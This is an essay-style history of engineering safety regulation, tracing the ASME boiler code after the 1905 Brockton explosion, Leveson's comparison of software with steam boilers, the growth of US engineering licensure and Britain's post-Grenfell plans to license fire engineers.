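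British deaths from boiler explosions had already begun to fall. They averaged 71 a year in the 1860s and 41 a year from 1878 to 1885, even though the number of boilers in use grew rapidly. In 1905 boilers killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson. America had about twice as many people, which explains only a small part of the difference. Leveson credits standards that Britain enforced late in the century. Those standards are unlikely to explain the early part of the fall, because by Bartrip's account Parliament was enforcing hardly anything then. He points to private inspection, steel replacing wrought iron from 1865, drilled and machine-riveted seams, better medical care and an 1880 law on employers' liability, but does not claim to know how much each contributed.

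American factories relied on insurers too. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions nationwide in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. *Boiler Explosions*, from the company's journal, The Locomotive, includes a table from early 1890 that lists a total of 8,746 defects found by Hartford's inspectors, including fractured plates and overloaded safety valves. But the inspectors had also passed the boiler involved in the worst American factory explosion of the period.

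### Brockton

On the morning of 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, bringing down part of the building. Fire followed within minutes, and 58 people died. Hartford had insured the boiler. According to the company's own account, reprinted in *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), inspectors had examined the boiler throughout its fourteen years and found no defects at the last internal inspection, on 28 December 1904. The factory had apparently not used it again until the day before the explosion.

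People usually blamed such accidents on low water and a careless attendant. But at Brockton the soft-metal plug that would have melted in low water was intact. The maker had formed the shell by overlapping the edges of the plates and riveting them together in a *lap seam*. A hidden crack can start between the plates of a lap seam and run deep into the metal before any steam leaks out. Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test could find such a crack. The district attorney said the person morally responsible was whoever had devised this type of boiler.

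Inspectors could only judge the boiler in front of them, so better inspection would not have saved the factory. Massachusetts needed a rule about which boilers could be built. After a second shoe-factory explosion, at Lynn in 1906, the governor demanded action. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) reports that the state passed a law on operating and inspecting boilers in 1907, after manufacturers had complained of "needless government interference". A five-man Board of Boiler Rules published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Ohio drafted its own law in 1911.

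Manufacturers now might face different rules in every state. That year the president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a single code. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. Some makers objected to limits on pressure, railway managers wanted separate rules, and a Philadelphia boiler engineer, John Parker, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The society published the first edition, which was dated 1914 and had 114 small pages, in 1915.

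The code appeared ten years after Brockton and four years after Meier's proposal. ASME could move quickly because it already had the Massachusetts rules, half a century of insurers' inspection records, and members who made and used boilers.

### How the code works

A boiler under the ASME code goes through five steps.

1. **Materials.** The maker buys plate that meets a written specification for strength and composition. Since 1943 ASME has numbered these specifications to match those of ASTM, the American standards body for materials, as a notice in ASME's *Code for Unfired Pressure Vessels* explains.
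2. **Design.** The maker calculates the thickness of each part from a formula that includes a *safety factor*, the ratio between the load that would break the part and the load the code allows.
3. **Inspection.** An authorised inspector, who typically works for an insurer or a government and is independent of the maker, checks the calculations and materials, visits during construction and watches the pressure test.
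4. **Stamp.** If the boiler passes, the maker marks it with the code's symbol. Only companies that ASME has accredited may do this.
5. **Law.** A state makes the code compulsory by adopting it. New York's boiler rules took effect in two stages, in July 1917 and January 1918. By the early 2000s forty-nine states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the ASME code, according to ASME.

The thickness formula can be derived by treating a cylindrical shell as two half-cylinders that the steam pushes apart. On each inch of length, the steam pushes with a force equal to the pressure *P* times the diameter, or 2*PR*, where *R* is the radius. Two walls of thickness *t* resist it, and if the metal breaks at a stress *S*, they can hold 2*tS*. Setting these equal gives a bursting pressure of *tS/R*.

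Two corrections make this safe to use. A riveted seam is weaker than solid plate, so the designer multiplies the strength by the joint's *efficiency*, *E*, which is the seam's strength as a fraction of the plate's. She then divides by the safety factor *F*. Rearranged for thickness:

*t* = *P* × *R* × *F* ÷ (*S* × *E*)

A riveted boiler shell 72 inches across, working at 100 psi, needed plate about 0.385 inches thick. This assumes a typical safety factor of 5, a good joint of 85 per cent efficiency, and a plate strength of 55,000 psi, which Pennsylvania Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure* still gives as the assumed strength of old plate of unknown quality. With a radius of 36 inches, the calculation is 100 × 36 × 5 ÷ (55,000 × 0.85). The maker would use the next standard size up, perhaps 13/32 of an inch.

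The Brockton boiler was also 72 inches across, but its plates were only 3/8 of an inch thick. If its lap seam was about 70 per cent efficient, the same formula allows about 80 psi and predicts bursting at about 400. A hidden crack that destroyed four-fifths of the seam's strength would have lowered the bursting pressure to the allowed pressure. For this reason the 1914 code not only applied the formula but also required large shells to have butt joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted cover strips.

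The evidence that the code itself saved lives is weaker than the code's reputation suggests. ASME calls the safety record of code-built vessels outstanding but gives no death rates. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also credits codes and standards for the reliability of modern vessels. But boilermakers later replaced riveted seams with welds, steel improved, and factories switched from their own steam engines to electric motors. These changes would have reduced deaths even without a code. The stronger argument for the code is that it banned a joint that had killed people and that no inspector could check.

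### Is software repeating the history of steam?

Leveson, who published a journal version of her paper in 1994, thought software closely resembled early steam boilers. Programmers were using software to control dangerous machines before researchers understood why programs failed, just as steamboat owners used high-pressure boilers before anyone understood steam. Inventors kept producing new software methods and tools, but few people tested whether they worked. Accident investigators blamed operators for mistakes that bad design made likely. Many people building safety-critical software lacked training in software, in the machine it controlled, or in both.

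Her best example is a safety technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version and accepts the majority's answer. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where three copies of a component rarely wear out at the same moment. But software fails because of mistakes in its design, and separate teams may make similar mistakes in the difficult parts of a problem. Experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions would fail independently, yet by her account most computerised commercial aircraft used the method. Similarly, French law required the soft-metal plugs on boilers before anyone had checked how they behaved under pressure.

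This part of her comparison holds up well. The Franklin Institute's work also supports it, because a few years of cheap experiments disproved theories that practical men had held for decades.

The comparison is much weaker as a guide to what regulators should do, because the boiler code depends on physical properties that software lacks. The formula works because strength changes smoothly. A plate that is 10 per cent thicker is about 10 per cent stronger, so extra thickness gives a margin against errors the designer hasn't thought of. Software has no equivalent of thickness. One wrong character may have no effect for years and then cause a failure on a particular input, and a test at one and a half times the normal load would probably miss it.

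Designers can still build a safety margin around the software. Leveson praised the shutdown system at a Canadian nuclear plant, which had about 6,000 lines of simple code and hardware devices to catch some of its errors. She contrasted it with the proposed system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which had 100,000 lines and combined control with shutdown. She also described the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose makers removed the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the program. The machine gave several patients massive overdoses. A rule requiring independent physical safeguards on dangerous machines would work much as the boiler code does, but it would not help with a payroll system or a hospital's patient records.

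Boilers also corrode and crack, so a yearly test can find new damage. An unchanged program does not wear out, and its faults are there from the day of release, although changes in the systems around it can expose them. The Brockton lap seam resembles a software fault more than ordinary corrosion does, because the weakness was in the design and every boiler of that type shared it. Software also has attackers who search for its flaws, which boilers did not.

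The most awkward difference between boilers and software is that software keeps changing. A stamp certifies one boiler built from one set of drawings, and that boiler may stay nearly the same for thirty years. A developer may change a program several times a day, and any change can introduce a new fault. An inspector who had to approve every version would either halt updates or approve them without reading them. A regulator could instead approve the way a company tests and releases its software, much as ASME accredits manufacturers. For some programs, a developer can also rerun a machine-checked proof after each change.

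Engineers still find the idea of a code for software attractive. When members of a system-safety mailing list were discussing an article by Jack Ganssle on the subject, Tockey (2018), in *A Fire Code for Software?*, referred them to Leveson's paper.

Her recommendation was more cautious than that use of it suggests. She warned that a bad standard could fix unproven methods in law, that the companies with most to gain might write it, and that manufacturers might feel no duty to go beyond it. She preferred standards that set general criteria and left the choice of method to competent people who would take personal responsibility for it. She noted that many American government standards already required a licensed Professional Engineer on critical projects, but that nothing similar applied to the software engineers working beside them.

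## American states license engineers, 1907 to 1947, and what the licence achieved

The licensed engineers whom Leveson described, working beside unlicensed programmers, belong to a system that began with bad maps in Wyoming.

### Water maps in Wyoming

Anyone who wanted to irrigate land with Wyoming's water had to apply to the state for a permit and file a map of the streams, canals, reservoirs and fields involved. When Clarence Johnston became State Engineer in 1903, he found the records in poor condition. Lawyers, notaries and others were drawing the maps and signing them as engineers or surveyors, according to *The History of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying* (2020), the council of state licensing boards' own account. Johnston and some colleagues drafted a bill to stop this. People who profited from the lack of rules fought it, but the legislature passed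 it in 1907. Charles Bellamy passed the new board's test and received the first licence on 8 August, according to the ASCE Texas Section.

Wyoming passed its law because officials couldn't tell from the maps who was entitled to which water. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* traces the state laws to well-publicised construction failures that killed people, and that may be true of later states.

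Johnston had an advantage over most officials because every map passed through his office before anyone could lawfully take the water. He saw the bad work himself, and the state could turn away a map from an unlicensed person. The law only had to specify a document and who could sign it. Much of the work that American states reserve for engineers still has to pass through a public office in this way. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), only a licensed engineer may prepare, sign and seal plans for submission to a public authority.

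### Forty years to cover the country

Louisiana passed a licensing law in 1908, and Illinois began regulating structural engineers in 1915. According to Todd (2017), a history of the Florida board by one of its former chairmen, Wyoming and Louisiana regulated only certain kinds of engineering, and Florida passed the first law to cover the whole field in 1917.

Florida's engineers won a licensing law five months after forming a state society, without a disaster to prompt it. In 1916 Orlando's city engineer wrote to the dean of engineering at the University of Florida to propose the society, because unqualified people were building much of the state's infrastructure. The Florida Engineering Society first met that December. In February 1917 it appointed a committee to draft a licensing bill, and the legislature passed the bill in May. By Todd's account, the society's leaders knew that a bill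 would be hard to pass without a statewide body of engineers behind it. The governor appointed a board of five, whose members received the first five licences.

Florida is an extreme case of a common pattern. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, dated the licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. For nine major occupations, they compared states before and after practitioners founded a state association. The chance that a state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years. National associations had no such direct effect. The rise is hard to interpret because practitioners may found an association partly to get a law, as Florida's engineers did.

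Eighteen states passed licensing laws between 1918 and 1922, and then the pace slowed. NSPE counts 28 states with laws in 1934 and 17 more that passed them between 1935 and 1940, with Montana last in 1947. A survey for the boards' council found 35 laws by 1935, so seven of those 17 states acted within about a year.

Many opponents of licensing were engineers. In the nineteenth century, prominent engineers admitted that somebody should stop unqualified practitioners, but feared that a state law would give politicians control of the profession. ASCE supported the Wyoming bill but otherwise resisted state licensing until about 1910, when it issued its own model law. In 1929 C. J. Ullrich of the American Association of Engineers told the boards' council that the profession had split by age over licensing. Younger engineers, often graduates, expected to pass an examination, he said, while older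 ones who had risen through experience were less sure of themselves and opposed the laws.

Several things probably explain the rush after 1934. The national societies had agreed on a Model Law in 1932, and the council's secretary said in 1935 that most new state laws followed it. Engineers in four north-eastern states had organised NSPE, which admitted only licensed engineers and campaigned for more laws. Engineers also faced competition from architects, who had persuaded the New York legislature to let only architects design buildings that cost more than $10,000. David Steinman, the bridge designer who led the founding of NSPE, blamed engineers for organising too late to prevent this.

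The Depression may have both helped and hindered licensing. Many engineers stopped paying for their certificates, and some called registration a nuisance, but scarce work gives practitioners a reason to keep newcomers out. Carollo and colleagues found that occupations facing more competition from European immigrants in an earlier period were more likely to become regulated. Something similar could have happened among engineers in the 1930s, but nobody has tested that.

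Licensing laws had little effect until someone enforced them. Indiana gave its board the power to prosecute offenders but no money to do it. When Florida's board hired a deputy to check everyone advertising as an engineer, he found about 200 people without a licence. Roughly half took the examination and the others left the state. New York's engineers went through the telephone directory and wrote to 129 people who were advertising unlawfully. Of these, 82 changed their advertisements and 6 obtained licences. One New Yorker received sixty days in the workhouse for putting "Civil Engineer" on his letterhead.

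### What let Texas act in ten weeks

On 18 March 1937 natural gas that had leaked under a school at New London, Texas, exploded and killed nearly 300 pupils and teachers. The governor signed an Engineering Registration Act on 28 May, seventy-one days later. *The Texas Engineering License* (2013), which reprints the licensing board's own account, says legislators passed the Act as an emergency measure because the public could not tell who was qualified to practise engineering.

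Texas legislators could act quickly because they could borrow from the Model Law and from more than thirty state statutes. Courts in several states had upheld such laws, and in a 1926 case about dentists the US Supreme Court had confirmed that a state could protect the public by examining practitioners. The legislature was also already in session. It met in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so if the explosion had happened that summer, the bill would have had to wait for a special session or for 1939. The law also cost the state little, since fees can fund a licensing board.

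The licence was only loosely related to the cause of the accident. The school had tapped a waste-gas line from a nearby oilfield to save on heating, and nobody noticed the leak because the gas had no smell. Protecting the title "engineer" would not have stopped school employees from connecting a pipe. Texas also required gas suppliers to add a warning odour, which addressed the problem far more directly.

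California's case is similar. The St. Francis Dam, which stored water for Los Angeles, collapsed on 12 March 1928 and killed more than 400 people. At its next regular session, in 1929, the legislature passed a law licensing civil engineers. William Mulholland, the city's chief water engineer, had designed the dam without any independent review. He was self-taught, but he was the most famous water engineer in the West, and any board in the 1920s would surely have licensed him on his record. In this he resembles Sir Thomas Bouch, the designer of the Tay Bridge. The inquest jury concluded that nobody, however eminent, should have sole judgement over a great dam. A second law of 1929 addressed this by putting dams under state supervision.

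Disasters sped up licensing, but mainly where engineers had a draft law ready. They were less useful for deciding what the law should say.

### From student to seal

The route to a licence is now much the same in every state. NSPE lists four requirements, and engineers who meet them take on further duties.

1. **Accredited degree.** She completes an accredited four-year degree in engineering.
2. **Fundamentals examination.** Usually in her last year, she takes a test of the mathematics, science and basic engineering that the degree should have covered.
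3. **Supervised work.** She spends four years in engineering under a Professional Engineer. The work has to become more demanding as she goes on, a rule that dates from a 1938 report by the boards' council, which complained that boards often simply counted years.
4. **Practice examination.** She takes a second test, in a branch of engineering, on the kind of problem a working engineer meets.
5. **Seal.** The state licenses her and she obtains a stamp with her name and licence number, which she puts on drawings and reports.
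6. **Responsible charge.** She may seal only work over which she has had direct control. She can use other people's calculations, but not stamp a finished design that she had no part in.
7. **Discipline.** If she is negligent or dishonest, or takes on work beyond her competence, the board can fine her or revoke the licence.

In most states the licence covers engineering in general, and each engineer has to judge which jobs she is competent to do. John Knight and Nancy Leveson point this out in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), a report by a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery. They also note that only the person who authorises a design needs a licence, however many others worked on it. The engineers who wrote the early laws foresaw this arrangement. In 1937 Steinman opposed a draft that defined professional engineering as supervising other engineers, because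 he feared that unqualified people would then practise under one licensed engineer. He wanted every practising engineer to hold a licence, but this was not adopted.

The states took far longer to standardise their examinations than to pass licensing laws. In 1929 three boards gave only an oral examination, six only a written one and eight gave both. A committee found that most of the tests were below the level a recent graduate should manage. The boards' council approved a uniform three-day examination in the early 1930s, but in 1938 its committee reported that few boards had taken any notice of it. According to NSPE's *Professional Regulation*, eight north-eastern states shared a fundamentals test in 1955, and 277 students sat it. Thirty states gave the first national version in 1965, and a national practice examination followed in 1966. The boards did not all use both until 1984.

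| Part of the system | Began | Covered the country | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State licensing laws | 1907 | 1947 | 40 |
| Accreditation of degrees | 1932 | 1937 | 5 |
| Common examinations | 1933 | 1984 | 51 |

Boards had no pressing reason to agree. Each had its own statute, and several delegates to the council thought the states should keep the power to judge engineers. The lack of agreement made things harder for engineers who worked across state lines. The council printed 5,000 application forms for a card that boards would accept from one another, but the cards never worked properly and the council abandoned them. Illinois could not join the scheme because its law required every applicant to sit a written examination.

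States use common examinations, but pass rates averaged about 40 per cent in California and over 80 per cent in Idaho, according to *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018). California's extra tests for civil engineers, on earthquakes and surveying, may explain part of the gap.

### Inspecting the colleges

Accreditation was the quickest part of the system to build, and licensing boards were among those that wanted it. In 1926 a committee of the boards' council used college catalogues to draw up a first list of acceptable colleges. A year later it removed colleges whose teaching did not match their catalogues. It also refused to list mail-order schools that advertised in popular magazines, promising that students who spent $50 on books would soon earn $500 or more a month.

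New York's board and ASCE had lists of their own, so in 1932 the main engineering societies, the teachers' society and the boards' council jointly formed the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD). It divided the country into seven regions and wrote to ask each college president whether he wanted an inspection. A college that agreed filled in a long questionnaire, and a committee then visited to look at the teaching, the students' work, the library and the records of graduates. The committee could recommend full approval, approval for two years, approval once the college had made certain changes, or refusal. The ECPD judged each course separately, so a college could win approval for civil engineering and be refused it for chemical engineering.

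Inspections began in November 1935. By 1937 the ECPD had listed 107 colleges, 66 of them without conditions. Eleven colleges from the boards' 1928 list were missing; four of them had declined a visit, and some of the others had failed.

The scheme had effects almost at once. Oregon's state college won only provisional approval for three courses and none for chemical engineering, and its president reported that this led directly to money for a new $450,000 chemistry building. The inspections also drew complaints. The president of the University of Florida chaired a committee of college presidents to look into whether they were fair, and the dean of the university's engineering school thought inspectors applied different standards in different regions.

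Colleges could refuse, but boards all over the country used the list, so a college's president could easily see the harm in refusing. A single committee could also finish the job, because it needed the cooperation of a few hundred people at most, rather than forty-eight legislatures and tens of thousands of engineers. The ECPD later became ABET, which still accredits American engineering courses.

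### Sparing the older men

The boards dealt with the opposition of established engineers by not examining most of them. This practice, known as grandfathering, lasted for decades in America. In 1932 the boards' council set up a national certificate that exempted from examination engineers with a recognised degree and four years' experience, and those with twelve years of distinguished practice. In 1934 the ECPD likewise recommended leaving thousands of established engineers alone and introducing a test for newcomers in stages up to 1938.

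The debate in 1936 was partly about pride. Daniel Mead of ASCE joked that he probably could not pass an examination. Charles Scott, a Yale professor, replied that if so, something must be wrong with the examination. According to NCEES, boards could not examine everyone, largely because many distinguished older engineers refused.

C. T. Olmsted of the Michigan board found over twelve years that many graduates failed his examination the first time and some failed repeatedly, although several states would have licensed them on their degrees alone. Age made very little difference to candidates' results, and the older ones often did better on professional subjects. The older engineers who sat the test may have been the confident ones, so the results do not prove that the others would have passed. They do suggest that older engineers' fears of the examination were exaggerated, and that a degree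 was a poorer substitute for an examination than most boards assumed.

Grandfathering made the laws possible, but it weakened the licence for a generation. An engineer who held a licence in 1940 had satisfied a state board but had not necessarily passed a test. Steinman told the council that "exemption cannot make a man an engineer", and in 1937 he persuaded it to stop granting its national certificate to people licensed through an exemption.

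### The industrial exemption

Employers also had to be satisfied. Most of them opposed strict rules, according to Hur and colleagues, but would accept licensing if they could keep using unlicensed people for most tasks. This led to the industrial exemption, which lets a manufacturer's engineers design its products without a licence. Nearly every state now has some version of it. Many states also exempt public utilities, and federal employees are generally exempt.

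The main argument for the exemption is that firms can judge the engineers they hire, which is the reason Law and Kim gave for engineers being licensed late. As a company, a manufacturer is also responsible for its products, and federal regulators check the designs of aircraft and some other dangerous products.

Still, the exemption produces some odd boundaries. An engineer who designs a multi-storey car park needs a licence, while one who designs the brakes of the cars inside it does not. The share of engineers who hold a licence follows the same line. Hur and colleagues give these figures, from the boards' council for 1995 and a federal household survey for 2012:

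| Branch | Licensed in 1995 | Licensed in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 44% | 31% |
| Electrical | 9% | 9% |
| Industrial | 8% | 9% |

The sources differ, so the fall among civil engineers may not be real. NSPE gives a higher overall figure of more than 500,000 licence holders, about 28 per cent of 1.8 million working engineers, but its count probably includes people who have retired or moved into management. On any of these figures, most American engineers work without a licence.

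The federal exemption caused anger early on. In 1934 W. Austin Smith of Florida complained to the boards' council that New Deal agencies had turned insurance agents and hot-dog sellers into engineers and surveyors.

A more recent accident involved work covered by the exemption for utilities. On 13 September 2018 a gas company was replacing an old main in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts. Workers disconnected the main from the supply while it still held the sensors that controlled the pressure. The control equipment registered falling pressure and fed in more gas. This overloaded the pipes to thousands of homes, which started fires and explosions and killed one person. The plans did not mention moving the sensors, and no Professional Engineer had reviewed the plans because state law did not require it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, recommended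 ending the exemption. On 31 December Massachusetts passed a law requiring an engineer's seal on such plans.

That took about three and a half months, and as in Texas, the legislators could add a rule to an existing system. A licensed reviewer might also have missed the sensors, but she would have had to look at the whole plan and sign it.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, during a crowded dance. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200. The hotel had been open for about a year.

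The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original drawings, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor beams and down to the second-floor walkway, so the nut under each fourth-floor beam held up only the fourth-floor walkway. The steel fabricator wanted to avoid threading such long rods and proposed two shorter sets, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beams and another from those beams to the second floor.

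The change doubled the load on the critical joint, though it looks harmless. If the load from one walkway at each rod is *P*, the nut under the fourth-floor beam carries *P* in the first arrangement, because the rod takes the lower walkway's load straight to the ceiling. In the second, the lower walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the same nut carries 2*P*.

The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory that investigated the collapse, found that even the first arrangement would have had only about 60 per cent of the strength that the city's building code required. The walkways as built put twice the load on a joint of about the same strength, so they had roughly 30 per cent of the required strength and could hold little more than their own weight.

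Jack Gillum was the engineer of record, and his seal was on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who ran the project for Gillum's firm, also held a Missouri licence. The firm had reviewed and approved the fabricator's drawings, which showed the two sets of rods. In 1984 Missouri's licensing board brought a complaint against both men. They argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The judge rejected this and held that an engineer who seals a design can't pass the responsibility for it to somebody else. He found them guilty of gross negligence in November 1985, the board revoked their licences in January 1986, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 1988. Prosecutors had found no grounds for criminal charges.

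The board identified two people and took away their right to practise in the state. A court awarding damages would not have done this, and damages are mostly paid by companies and their insurers. After the Brockton boiler explosion, the district attorney could only blame whoever had devised that type of boiler.

But the licence did not prevent the collapse. Both men had met the state's requirements, and the board acted only after 114 people had died, and then took four and a half years. Its ruling did not automatically cancel the licences the men held in other states. Most boards have been less active than Missouri's. California's board revoked about thirty licences in the 1930s, which NCEES calls exceptional and attributes to the board having enough money for permanent staff.

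### Pay and numbers

There is little evidence that the licence raised engineers' pay or held down their numbers, as it should have if it mainly protected them from competition.

Hur and colleagues scored each state on how hard it was to become a licensed engineer there, giving up to three points for the education required, up to three for experience, and one for each of five other requirements, such as the examinations and continuing education. The average score rose slightly, from 6.94 in 1995 to 7.25 in 2012. They then used a large federal household survey to compare the hourly earnings of civil, electrical and industrial engineers in the strictest states with earnings elsewhere from 2001 to 2012.

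They did this first without adjustment, and then adjusting for the engineers' age, education, experience and other characteristics, and for lasting differences between states and between years. The table shows how much more engineers earned in the strictest states. The last column is the standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as evidence of an effect.

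| | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Standard error (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three branches | +2.4% | +0.7% | 1.6 |
| Civil | +1.3% | −0.8% | 2.3 |
| Electrical | +2.3% | +2.6% | 2.8 |
| Industrial | +4.2% | −1.4% | 3.4 |

After adjustment, there is no detectable effect on pay in any branch. Engineers in the strictest states worked about 1 per cent longer hours, but this difference was also statistically insignificant after adjustment. Hur and colleagues conclude that the regulation of engineers is "too diffuse" to affect pay or hours.

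That seems a reasonable reading, but the study could easily have missed a benefit to the people who hold licences. The survey did not ask who had one, so the comparison covers every engineer in the state. If a licence raised an electrical engineer's pay by 10 per cent, average pay would rise by only about 0.9 per cent, because 9 per cent of electrical engineers hold one. That is far less than the study could detect.

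The scores are also doubtful. Hur and colleagues list twelve states, including New Jersey, Oregon and Wisconsin, as requiring no professional examination, although NSPE reports that every board was giving one by 1984. Perhaps those statutes left the examination to the board's own rules. Hur and colleagues also estimate that requiring the examination lowered engineers' pay by about 10 per cent, based on Ohio and Arkansas, the only two states they recorded as introducing it in this period. They call this effect small, but 10 per cent is large and hard to believe, and two states are too few to support it.

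The result for engineers differs from what economists find for some other licensed work. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) examined occupations that American states license to differing degrees. They estimated that licensing raised wages and hours but cut employment, and that it destroyed about 12 per cent of the value workers and consumers gain from an occupation, with workers bearing most of the loss. Engineering licences restrict much less, because they reserve only a narrow band of work and most engineers can practise without one.

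The early history supports the same conclusion. Law and Kim also tested whether licensing laws kept people out. They compared growth in the number of workers in eleven occupations between censuses from 1880 to 1930, in states with and without a licence. Because larger occupations are more likely to obtain a law, they used the number of other occupations a state licensed to help isolate the law's effect. Licensing slowed growth in the number of architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians, but had no significant effect for engineers.

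Law and Kim interpret their results as evidence that states licensed professionals mainly to help buyers judge them, rather than to limit competition. For engineers, it is at least as likely that the licence was too weak to limit competition or tell buyers much. By 1930 fewer than thirty states had a law, few boards could enforce one, and most boards licensed established engineers without an examination.

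### Safety

Legislatures gave public safety as their reason for licensing engineers, but nobody appears to have measured whether licensing made the public safer. The best evidence is remarks by people who ran the system, such as Johnston, who wrote that "a most astonishing change took place within a few months" in Wyoming's maps.

Law and Kim did test quality for physicians, and their method shows what a study of engineers would need. They scored each state on the strictness of its medical licensing and compared the scores with death rates from particular causes. Stricter states did not have lower overall death rates, or fewer deaths from cancer, which doctors of the time could do little about. They did have fewer deaths from appendicitis, in childbirth and among infants, where a competent doctor could make a difference. This pattern is more convincing evidence for licensing than fewer deaths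 of every kind would have been, because a richer or healthier state would probably have had those anyway.

The equivalent study for engineers would compare collapses of structures that the law reserved for licensed engineers with collapses of other structures, before and after each state's law. The period from Wyoming's law in 1907 to Montana's in 1947 would suit this comparison because states acted at different times. But collapses are rare, and no federal office seems to have counted them by state as the Commissioner of Patents counted steamboat explosions. Many cities also adopted building codes and began checking plans in the same decades, which would have prevented some collapses whether or not the designer had a licence.

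## Fire engineers after Grenfell: a licence being built now

Texas passed its licensing law seventy-one days after the New London school explosion. Britain is taking far longer to license fire engineers, the specialists who work out how a building will contain a fire and how the people inside will escape. On 14 June 2017 fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. Nine and a half years later, anyone in Britain may still call themselves a fire engineer and do the work. Ministers have promised a licence. They expect to carry out all the recommendations of the public inquiry into the fire by the end of 2029, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026).

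Most of the remaining time will go on deciding which work to reserve for licensed engineers, finding enough qualified people and getting a bill through Parliament. Little of the delay is due to opposition. The government accepted every recommendation about fire engineers in full, and the experts it consulted found broad agreement that the reform was sensible and urgent.

### The strategy that nobody finished

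The fire climbed the tower mainly because a recent refurbishment had covered it in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The project's fire engineering firm, Exova, was supposed to produce a *fire safety strategy*, the document that explains how a building should perform in a fire. The Inquiry found that Exova never completed the strategy or properly assessed the new cladding, and that the client and the architect failed to make sure it did. Everyone involved in choosing the materials thought somebody else was responsible for the safety of those materials.

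A licence for fire engineers therefore fits the cause of this disaster better than the Texas licence fitted the gas explosion. The Inquiry recommended that anyone building or refurbishing a *higher-risk building* (broadly, a block of flats, hospital or care home at least 18 metres or seven storeys high) should have to submit a strategy by a registered fire engineer before starting work. The engineer would review the strategy and submit it again when the work was finished. Under that rule, the regulator would have noticed an unfinished strategy. But the Inquiry also found that the makers of the cladding and insulation had systematically misled customers about fire tests. A licensed engineer working from false test results might have approved the wall.

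### From the Inquiry to a timetable

In September 2024 the Inquiry published its Phase 2 report, on how the tower came to be so dangerous. It recommended that the law recognise and protect the profession of fire engineer, and that an independent body set standards, keep a register and regulate conduct. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Building Regulations* records that the report also called for more places on master's courses, to speed up the creation of the profession. Ministers accepted the findings in February 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Recommendations* (2025), and set up an expert panel in April.

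The table combines what has happened with the dates in the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Fire | June 2017 |
| Inquiry's Phase 2 report | September 2024 |
| Expert panel begins work | April 2025 |
| Panel's Authoritative Statement and government's Next Steps paper | 17 December 2025 |
| Transitional Board begins work | By July 2026 |
| Public consultation on the details | Planned for October to December 2026 |
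| New master's courses | Planned for 2027 |
| Bill introduced in Parliament | Planned for 2027 to 2029 |
| Regulations requiring a fire safety strategy | Planned for 2029, after a possible second consultation |
| Only registered fire engineers may write the strategy | No date |

The Inquiry made its recommendation more than seven years after the 2017 fire. The government then moved fairly quickly until it needed Parliament to act.

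The panel's quickest achievement was the Authoritative Statement, an agreed account of what a competent fire engineer should know, which took eight months. It lists the fields a fire engineer must understand, including fire dynamics, human behaviour, building structures and the needs of firefighters, and leaves detailed standards to others (Fire Engineers Advisory Panel, 2025). The list is detailed enough to plan a university course, but not yet to decide who fails an exam. Because it falls well short of a body of knowledge, it does little to contradict Parnas's prediction that every attempt to write one for software will fail.

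The panel's definition of a fire engineer drew on one from Professional Engineers Ontario, the body that licenses engineers in that Canadian province. The panel referred the future regulator to earlier attempts to define the subject for the full set of attributes. The oldest of these was a 1980 paper by D. J. Rasbash.

The Transitional Board now has to turn the statement into a competency framework, education standards and routes to registration. Its members include Barbara Lane, José Torero and Luke Bisby, who all gave expert evidence to the Inquiry. The Institution of Fire Engineers (IFE), the main professional body, has a seat, as do the Architects Registration Board, which already runs a statutory register, and the Engineering Council, which runs the voluntary register for engineers.

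### What the licence would cover

The UK government's *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025) proposes both a protected title and reserved work. Once the law takes effect, only registered people could call themselves fire engineers or carry out certain fire engineering tasks, mainly preparing the fire safety strategy.

No authoritative definition of a fire safety strategy exists, and fire engineers currently write them in different ways. The panel thinks each one should contain:

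- a description of every feature of the building that fire could affect, or that helps to prevent or control it;
- a technical demonstration of how the building will perform throughout a fire, including the assumptions behind it and any uncertainties;
- an explanation of how the safety systems depend on one another and how reliable they are;
- a description of how people will be kept safe, including those who are vulnerable;
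- a plan for how firefighters will get in and work;
- a plan for managing, inspecting and maintaining the building over its lifetime.

The second item is probably the most important. Many British tower blocks rely on a "stay put" policy, under which residents remain in their flats unless fire reaches them. The policy assumes walls, floors and doors will hold a fire inside the flat where it starts. Combustible cladding makes that assumption unsafe because fire can travel up the outside and come in through the windows. An engineer who has to write the assumption down and show that it holds for the building with its new cladding is more likely to notice the problem.

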